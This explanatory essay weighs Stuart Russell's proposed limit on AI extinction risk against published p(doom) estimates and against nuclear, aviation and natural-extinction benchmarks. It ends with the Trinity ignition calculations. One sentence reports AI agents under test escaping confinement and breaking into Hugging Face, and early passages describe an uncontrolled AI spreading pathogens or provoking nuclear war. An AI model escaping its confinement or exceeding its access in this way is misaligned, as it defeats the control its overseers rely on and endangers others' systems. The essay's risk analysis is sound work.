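# How safe should advanced AI have to be? The arguments for a limit millions of times stricter than today's estimated risk

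## The gap between the risk people estimate and the risk they would allow

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some of the researchers closest to this work believe it could escape human control and cause human extinction, and a number of them put the probability at 10% or more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, argues that people would reasonably accept only a far smaller chance. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the acceptable level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He derived this figure by scaling down from the limits on nuclear accidents. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand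 the risks*, a December 2025 press interview, he gave a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion.

The fear concerns future systems. Russell told the news agency AFP, whose explainer appeared as Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that an out-of-control AI with humans in the way of its goals could make and spread new pathogens, or talk people into starting a nuclear war. Optimists reply that people have a long record of fixing dangerous technologies as problems emerge. They add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

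The 10% is an estimate of how likely the harm is, while Russell's one in 100 million is a risk tolerance, the largest chance of a given harm that a person, company or society is willing to accept. A risk threshold is a tolerance written down as a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. One person can consistently hold a high estimate and a low tolerance, and Russell's argument requires only that somebody's estimate be roughly right. He told the lawyers that he did not know how other experts had arrived at their percentages, but that nothing they said suggested the risk was anywhere near as low as his limit.

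### How the estimates reached the public

AI researchers have exchanged such figures for years under the name p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no percentage. Until September 2026, people in the field discussed their estimates mostly among themselves.

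NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) dates researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In his resignation post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote, without giving a percentage, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

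The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that the figure is his own, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he later said the risk from today's models is low.

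Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that timing may explain the reaction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios notes that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody outside would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Many people therefore took Hubinger's post as a safety alarm.

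### What each estimate measures

Hubinger's figure is for an unusually specific event, AI killing every human within ten years. Most of the other figures cited alongside it are for a different outcome, a different period or both.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity over "the coming decades" at 10% to 20% (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On 9 September a BBC interviewer asked him about Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years. Hinton answered that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). He has therefore endorsed similar percentages for two different periods.

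He has also shortened his timeline. In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he says that he once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, although the quoted words do not make clear which event he was dating. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he told the Guardian in October, in remarks repeated in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Because he gives his percentages for that purpose, it would be a mistake to read much precision into them.

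Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This could include disasters that leave most people alive, and Axios gives no time span for the estimate. Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% also has no time span, and sources differ on which outcome it refers to. Axios lists it among estimates of extinction, while the 2025 interview with Russell gives 20% as Musk's probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity". The interview also gives Amodei's 25% and a figure of 10% from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as probabilities of that harm.

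Statements in late 2026 widened the range of estimates. In October, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, said it looked to him "more than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Business Today, *‘AI could end humanity in...’*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, sees virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026).

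Harford cites lower forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the predictions. In these forecasts, the chance that AI kills about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would also kill a billion people, so it can hardly be more likely. The forecasts therefore contradict Hubinger's estimate, whereas Amodei's 25% is compatible with Hubinger's.

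### One event, ten years, one year

Russell's limit is an annual risk, the probability that the harm happens in a given year. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. To compare them, suppose that the annual risk *p* is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − *p*)^10. A 10% risk over the decade leaves a 90% chance of getting through it, so

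(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.9, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year. A risk of 1% a year would give a total of only about 9.6%, because the later years carry risk only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

The same formula makes the other estimates that come with a time span comparable. The table includes a view that the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes as not extreme in some circles, though he does not hold it himself, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

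| Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Annual risk, if even |
|---|---|---|---|
| View that Gowers describes: 30% | AI kills everyone | 5 years | 6.9% |
| Soares: over 50% | Humans no longer around | 10 years | over 6.7% |
| Hubinger: over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 1.05% |
| Hinton: 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades", if that means 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| AI forecasters that Harford cites: under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | To 2050 | under 0.21% |
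| Amodei: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | No conversion possible |
| Musk: up to 20% | Extinction or catastrophic harm | None given | No conversion possible |

An annual risk of 1.05% is about a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Comparing the raw 10% with the annual limit gives a ratio of ten million, which is ten times too high because the 10% covers more than one year. Russell said in the interview that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which is consistent with an annual risk of between 0.1% and 1% and the looser end of his range.

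Small slips in wording can also change the implied annual risk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", and the summary above the Los Angeles Times article uses "this decade". A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4% a year, more than double what Hubinger's words imply.

Spreading the risk evenly over the decade is convenient but probably wrong for AI. Hubinger considers present models low in risk and expects the danger to come from later ones. If the first five years carried no risk, each of the last five would need to carry about 2.1% to reach the same total. If all the risk fell in the year somebody first switched on a superintelligence, that year's risk would be 10%. An average over the decade can obscure one year that is far riskier than the rest, but a limit applied to every year would still cover that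 year.

A one-off probability gives the risk of a single act, such as launching one system, so converting it to an annual risk requires knowing how often the act takes place. Fifty launches a year, each with a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction, would together create a risk of about one in two million a year. That is fifty times Russell's limit, even though each launch alone might seem to meet it.

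The gap remains even with the lowest estimate in circulation, which L'Express gives as 0.1%. Spread over a full century, that is one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the risk Russell would allow. Only someone who, like Huang, thinks the probability is practically zero could claim that AI meets the limit.

### Weighing the risk by expected value

Expected value is the usual way to combine how likely an outcome is with how much it matters. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Gowers gives the example that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, because the world has more than eight billion people.

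With eight billion people, a one in 100 million chance each year that everyone dies amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance amounts to 84 million. These are averages, because in any given year either everyone would die in this way or no one would. A society might well treat a tiny chance of losing everyone as worse than 80 separate deaths, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Hinton considers AI a special case for a similar reason, saying that if it takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

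Expected value also counts benefits, so it does not automatically favour a strict limit. Suppose a single decision has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives. If success saved about 890 million people who would otherwise have died, the expected gain would match the expected loss. Anyone who expects successful superintelligence to save more lives than that could accept the 10% risk, provided they weigh lives saved and lives lost equally and consider nothing else.

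### Four responses to the gap

Russell argues that developers must show that the risk is below about one in 100 million a year, and that making the systems more capable is not sensible until they can. Others would accept a substantial chance of extinction for the benefits, above all the lives that superintelligence might save from disease and ageing, which would keep killing people during any delay. Developers tend to judge their own conduct against what rivals would do. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that a company that paused alone would leave development to less cautious competitors. Some people distrust the estimates altogether, and if they are right, nobody can say how wide the gap is. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific", and Huang calls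 Hinton's figure "not grounded on science".

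## The case for a limit scaled from nuclear power and aviation

Russell builds his limit for AI from one that he says people already accept for nuclear power. In the December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, the reasoning takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. People tolerate a nuclear meltdown about once in ten million years.
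2. Human extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.
3. The worse the harm, the smaller the chance of it that people should tolerate. The limit for extinction must therefore be lower, at one in 100 million to one in a billion a year.
4. The heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.
5. AI is therefore far too dangerous to allow until its developers can show that the risk is below the limit.

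The third step shows that the limit must be stricter, but not how much stricter. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter and gives no calculation for that choice. That factor is small compared with the difference in harm. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2005 estimated that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, and human extinction would kill two million times as many.

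The argument also works without the third step. Suppose people considered extinction no worse than a meltdown and allowed either once in ten million years. The risk Hubinger estimates, 10% over a decade or about 1.05% a year, would still be about 100,000 times higher than that limit.

In pre-trial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Russell used a second benchmark, saying that the risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids and similar hazards. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell combined the two benchmarks at a conference in Munich in January 2026. There he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year, ten times higher than in December, but kept the limit for AI at one in 100 million. If he had set the AI limit only by scaling the nuclear one, it would have risen too.

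### The published ratios, recomputed

Russell has given different figures for the gap. In December he put it at a factor of 100,000 to a million. In Munich he compared a risk of one in ten with a limit of one in 100 million, which gives a factor of ten million. Mint (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February he said engineers at leading AI companies had told him they put the probability at 60% or 70%. He concluded, "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million."

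The Munich figure is 0.1 divided by the limit of 10^-8. The New Delhi range comes from dividing 10% and 50% by the same limit, although the engineers' 60% to 70% would give 60 to 70 million. Neither calculation converts the risk to an annual one. Spreading the 10% over ten to a hundred years gives the December range.

The table compares four probabilities with a limit of one in 100 million a year. Every entry would be ten times larger if the limit were one in a billion.

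| Probability of extinction | All in one year | Spread evenly over 10 years | Spread evenly over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million times the limit | 1.05 million | 105,000 |
| 25% | 25 million | 2.8 million | 290,000 |
| 50% | 50 million | 6.7 million | 690,000 |
| 70% | 70 million | 11 million | 1.2 million |

The first column is right only if all the risk falls in a single year, such as the year somebody first runs a superintelligence. Russell's published ratios differ mainly because they imply different periods, and even the smallest puts AI's estimated risk at 100,000 times the limit.

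An annual estimate did come up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Russell testified. Local News Matters reports that at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. That adds up to between 9.6% and 26% over the decade, almost exactly the 10% to 25% that company heads have named, so the figures may just be those estimates converted to annual ones. At those rates, the annual risk from AI would be one million to three million times the looser end of Russell's limit.

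Musk's side told the court that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to testify about AI and its risks but excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if not adequately addressed. She wrote that an expert may not simply pass on other people's statements, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed what the opinion could prove.

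On 30 April she repeated that he could not discuss extinction in front of the jury, and added that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. According to SecurityWeek, he said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

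The order concerns the risk estimates Russell cites. It has no bearing on how much risk people should tolerate, which is his own part of the argument.

### What nuclear regulators require

Russell said in New Delhi that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year. The best-known rules on meltdowns are much looser.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Since these effects are hard to calculate, the Commission also uses two simpler measures. One is core damage frequency, the yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor. The other is the chance of a large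 early release of radioactive material, with a benchmark of one in 100,000. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have recommended the same core damage benchmark for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones.

One in ten million is thus a thousand times stricter than the US benchmark for a meltdown. It is also far lower than the industry's actual meltdown rate. Five large power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). The world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 years, so there has been about one meltdown for every 4,000 years of operation.

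Regulators do set figures close to Russell's for what may follow a meltdown. Finland's nuclear regulator limits the chance of a large radioactive release to one in two million a year. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an objective of exactly one in ten million a year for site accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements at that level, but a new plant should at least meet one in 100,000 a year.

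Regulators can tolerate a fairly high chance of core damage because a reactor has further barriers around the core. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. No further barrier would contain a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so its escape would be more like a large release of radioactive material than a meltdown.

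If Russell had started from the US benchmark for core damage and kept his factor of 10 to 100, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. This correction makes the gap 1,000 times smaller, but an annual risk of 1.05% would still exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,000 to 10,000.

The nuclear figures also apply to a single reactor or site. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance of at least one such accident somewhere would be about 4% a year. A limit on extinction risk, however, has to cover all developers and AI systems together, because every system endangers the same eight billion people. Each developer or system could account for only part of the total risk allowed.

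### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Britain also regulates individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given person. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the levels for Britain's nuclear industry. A member of the public's yearly risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

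Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts have given this phrase a fairly exact meaning since 1949. The operator may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose that 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in 50,000 chance a year of being killed by it. A new filter would halve that chance, preventing 0.1 expected deaths a year, or four over 40 years. The operator must install the filter if it costs £1 million, but not if it costs £10 billion. Even without the filter, the risk is only a fifth of the unacceptable level, so staying under a numerical limit does not by itself satisfy the law.

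The same duty would justify heavy spending to reduce the risk of extinction. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million when it assesses safety measures. Cutting the annual risk of extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, so it would justify spending £16 billion a year even before any allowance for gross disproportion. At Russell's limit of one in 100 million, removing the remaining risk would still be worth about £160 million a year. A regulator who followed this method would therefore keep asking for improvements even when the annual risk was far below one in a million, the level at which the risk to each individual is already broadly acceptable.

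### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has a limit that looks like the strict end of Russell's range. Koessler and colleagues, citing 1988 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, report that in the United States, each kind of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour.

Aviation authorities derived their limit from experience. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs had to do no worse, so the authorities allowed one accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred kinds of failure that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion per flight-hour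 for each. The total allowance of one in ten million is the same number that Russell attributes to nuclear power, but it applies to an hour of flight instead of a year.

Russell likens a future with superintelligence to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands. If we take the comparison literally, we can convert the aviation limit into an annual one. A plane that stayed in the air all year would fly 8,760 hours. At one in a billion per hour, each kind of failure would have about a one in 114,000 chance of bringing it down during the year. For a hundred kinds of failure, the total would be about one in 1,100. An annual risk of 1.05% is 12 times that.

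This standard applies to a plane with an ordinary number of passengers. If a plane carrying 200 people is allowed a one in 1,100 chance of crashing each year, and the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number aboard, the limit for a plane carrying eight billion would be about one in 46 billion. Aviation can therefore support a limit hundreds of thousands of times looser than one in a billion a year if the number of deaths is ignored, or about 46 times stricter if it is counted.

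### Scaling the limit to eight billion deaths

The British individual-risk levels don't depend on how many people die together. Extinction kills everyone, so an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year gives each person that same yearly risk of death. Under these levels, an extinction risk above one in 10,000 a year would be unacceptable, and one below one in a million a year would be broadly acceptable. Applying the levels this way doesn't require deciding whether extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

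Rules on societal risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills at least a given number of people at once, do take the number into account. The UK's Health and Safety Executive holds that an accident at a single major industrial installation that kills 50 people or more should happen at most once in 5,000 years, a yearly chance of 2 × 10^-4. The criterion covers accidents of that size and gives no figure for larger ones. One way to extend it is in inverse proportion to the number of deaths *N*, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

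limit = 2 × 10^-4 × 50/*N* = 0.01/*N*

For eight billion deaths, this gives a limit of 1.25 × 10^-12 a year, or about one in 800 billion. The rule allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. It therefore treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as equal to 1,000 accidents with one death each.

The Netherlands has used a stricter formula for plants that handle dangerous substances, under which the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths:

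limit = 10^-3/*N*^2

The formula allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 once in ten million years. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed chance falls a hundredfold, because the formula treats a large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. For eight billion deaths, the limit is a chance of about 1.6 × 10^-23 per year. A hazard at that level that had existed since the universe began, about 14 billion years ago, would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the disaster by now.

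| Source of the limit | Extinction limit per year | How far 1.05% a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, unacceptable above | 10^-4 | about 100 times |
| UK individual risk, broadly acceptable below | 10^-6 | about 10,000 times |
| Russell | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 1 million to 10 million times |
| UK societal criterion, extended in inverse proportion | about 10^-12 | about 8 billion times |
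| Dutch societal criterion, extended | about 10^-23 | nearly 10^21 times |

The limits in the table span 19 orders of magnitude, but the underlying rules differ much less for ordinary accidents. For an accident with 50 deaths, the British criterion gives 2 × 10^-4 and the Dutch formula gives 4 × 10^-7, which is 500 times lower. The rest of the spread comes from extending the rules from industrial accidents to all of humanity, which magnifies a small difference in how steeply each limit falls as deaths increase. Neither government had extinction in mind, and Dutch authorities could even depart from the formula for a chemical plant if they gave reasons.

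How steeply the limit should fall as the death toll rises depends on whether a death counts for more when many others die with it, a moral question that engineering practice cannot answer. Russell tightens the limit by a factor of only 10 to 100 between a meltdown, which might kill thousands, and the death of everyone. If the limit instead fell in inverse proportion to deaths, starting from 4,000 for a disaster like Chernobyl, it would tighten by a factor of two million, to about 5 × 10^-14.

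Regulatory practice is therefore consistent with a very wide range of limits, and someone with different views on large disasters could defend 10^-6 or 10^-12 just as well as one in 100 million. The claim that today's estimates are unacceptable is much better supported, because an annual risk of 1.05% exceeds even the loosest limit in the table by a factor of about 100. The AI forecasts that Harford cites are equivalent to at most 0.21% a year for a disaster that kills a billion people. If that disaster were extinction, the risk would be up to 21 times the loosest limit.

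The choice of limit matters most to people with very low estimates of the risk. The lowest estimate, about one in 100,000 a year if spread over a century, falls between the two British levels for individual risk. In that range, an activity may go ahead if its operators have done everything reasonably practicable to make it safer. Russell's limit and both societal criteria would rule out an activity with the same risk.

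### The natural extinction rate

Russell's second yardstick needs no scaling because it starts from a risk of extinction. Humanity has always faced some chance of dying out from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. If AI added no more risk than these do, nobody's prospects would change much.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. That is about one in 100 million a year, the looser end of Russell's range. Ord's rough estimate for all natural hazards together is one in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year, mostly from supervolcanoes. Russell spoke of the risk from "asteroids and so on", so the limit depends on which hazards that phrase covers. Including all natural hazards would make it a hundred times looser than counting only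 asteroids and comets.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall instead used only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction is *p*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *p*)^200,000. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, so a higher rate is also unlikely. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, which lowers the second bound to one in 870,000.

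Only a species that has survived can look back at its own record, so a long history might make the world seem safer than it is. The three researchers considered this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their bounds much. They also stressed that the result does not cover dangers our ancestors did not face.

The true rate could be far below these upper limits, but survival alone cannot show that it is as low as one in 100 million a year. A species with a natural extinction risk a hundred times higher, one in a million a year, would still have an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Support for Russell's number has to come from estimates for particular hazards, such as the risk of an asteroid impact based on the number of large asteroids and their orbits.

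The lowest ceiling is the one based on the genus *Homo*, and the estimated risk of 1.05% a year is about 9,000 times as high. The estimate therefore exceeds a limit based on natural extinction as well as Russell's limit, though by a smaller multiple.

The natural rate of extinction is still an odd guide to what risk people should accept, since nobody agreed to it. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids because people want the risk to be lower. The natural rate works better as a measure of negligible risk. A new danger equal to it would double the yearly risk of extinction, but the total would still be very low.

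### Whether limits for mature technologies apply to AI

Reactors and airliners are mature technologies, and engineers know in detail how they fail. Engineers can list the failures that could lead to an accident, measure how often each part breaks, and combine the results into a probability for the whole machine. The aviation limit depends on such a list, because it divides the total allowed risk among about a hundred kinds of failure.

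Nobody can yet draw up an equivalent list for a superintelligence. In his testimony, Russell called it "very difficult" to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because people do not understand how current systems work. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), a German-language interview, he says that developers must prove their systems safe, but concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI, while it is fairly simple to define for an aircraft. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about the most advanced systems. They note that some researchers have begun to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that established risk-management techniques have so far rarely been applied to such systems.

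A limit written for machines that engineers understand can also apply to one that they do not. The objection that it would be meaningless there confuses how much risk people would tolerate with how well anyone can measure it. People want the chance of extinction to be very small because of what they would lose, and they would lose just as much whether or not anyone understood the machine that caused it. Not understanding a system makes it harder to show that it meets the limit, and perhaps impossible when the limit is one in 100 million, but that is no reason to raise the limit. A company that could not calculate the risk of its new reactor would not get a licence by arguing that the usual figures did not apply.

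Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm also removes part of the difficulty with the word "safe". Russell asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Extinction is an unusually clear outcome, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice is safe.

A better argument against applying mature standards from the start comes from history. Early aircraft and many early industrial plants would have far exceeded today's risk limits. Societies allowed them anyway, learned from the accidents and tightened the rules as the machines improved. If governments had imposed a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour in 1910, there would have been no airlines to gather the experience that regulators later used to set it.

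This kind of learning works only if people are left to make changes after an accident. Early crashes killed the people on board and sometimes a few on the ground, and others redesigned the aircraft. People could learn from smaller AI disasters in the same way, which is a reason to set looser limits for them. This doesn't justify a loose limit on extinction, because nobody would be left to tighten it.

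Koessler and colleagues take a more moderate position. They consider risk thresholds better founded in principle than capability thresholds, which name a level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards but state no probability of harm. However, they judge present risk estimates too unreliable for a strict rule. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push a system past that point, and rely mainly on tests for those abilities. A limit such as Russell's would then help set the thresholds for those tests, but would not alone determine whether a system may be built.

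### Costs and benefits in existing limits

Regulators considered more than harm when they chose their numbers. Koessler and colleagues describe benefits as the key consideration in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. They say that anyone setting such a level must decide three things: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safety measures, and how to deal with uncertainty about the harms and benefits. Russell bases his limit for AI on the result of such decisions about nuclear power, without making them again for AI. Yet he said in Munich that people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable.

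A nuclear plant supplies electricity, which other plants can also supply. If superintelligence could end most disease, as its supporters hope, its benefits would be far greater, and the reasoning that allows a small risk for electricity might allow a larger one for cures. Both societal criteria scale the limit only by the number of deaths, so they account for the greater harm but not for any greater benefit.

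British regulators weigh costs and benefits only when a risk is below the level they consider unacceptable. Above that level, an activity may go ahead only in exceptional circumstances, however useful it is. The limit protects each person from bearing an excessive risk for other people's benefit, a principle of fairness that a calculation of total benefit would leave out. Regulators allow workers a higher risk than the public, up to about one in 1,000 a year, partly because workers are paid and have some choice. Even if everyone on Earth counted as a worker in the AI industry, an extinction risk of 1.05% a year would be about ten times the workers' limit.

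Supporters of superintelligence can answer that the fairness rule assumes a public that is already mostly safe. About 60 million people die every year, or roughly one in 130, many from diseases that a very capable AI might cure. For an old or sick person, a risk of one in 10,000 is tiny compared with their existing risk of death. Nuclear power has no such benefit, so its limits make no provision for a hazard that might also remove most of the other risks people face.

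Developers of such a technology would still have a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, so they would have to look for a safer way to get the same benefit. Russell thinks superintelligence can be made safe by following "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the companies are not on. If he is right, the benefits of AI justify only the risk that would remain on that safer path, plus whatever extra risk is worth taking to get the benefits sooner.

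## Earlier calculations of a risk to everyone: the Trinity test and particle colliders

A reactor or airliner accident can kill only a limited number of people, but physicists have occasionally had to judge whether an experiment might kill everyone. A few of them said how large a chance they would accept. The best-documented cases are the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, and two particle colliders that started up in 2000 and 2008.

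### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to work on the theory of the bomb. One of them, Hans Bethe, later recalled Edward Teller asking what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

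Teller set out the answer with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946. They treated the problem as an energy balance. Fusion heats the air, but the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything. The three physicists therefore calculated a safety factor:

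safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The reaction can spread only if the factor is below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was uncertain. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most powerful reaction they thought at all common. Even so, the energy losses were always greater than the gains. They were thousands of times greater at lower temperatures, but the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

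No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, so the margin was larger than a factor of 1.6. The particles that carry off the energy of a fusion travel about 57 metres, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose them before they heated it. To heat a sphere of that radius, a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all its energy went into the air. In practice, at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of around 100 million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* calls the necessary conditions "simply unattainable" with a nuclear bomb.

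The three physicists still saw a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. Their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, so they called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that to ignite the oceans, the water would need 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

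The physicists had reached a conclusion about the risk before Trinity, though on weaker evidence than they had a year later. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Bethe also recalled that they had done calculations before the test. Some people believe that nobody checked beforehand, because the report came a year after Trinity. Jason Matheny, in a note republished by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre he then directed, wrote that physicists did the calculations only after the test, and that by one account Fermi had put the chance of ignition as high as 10%.

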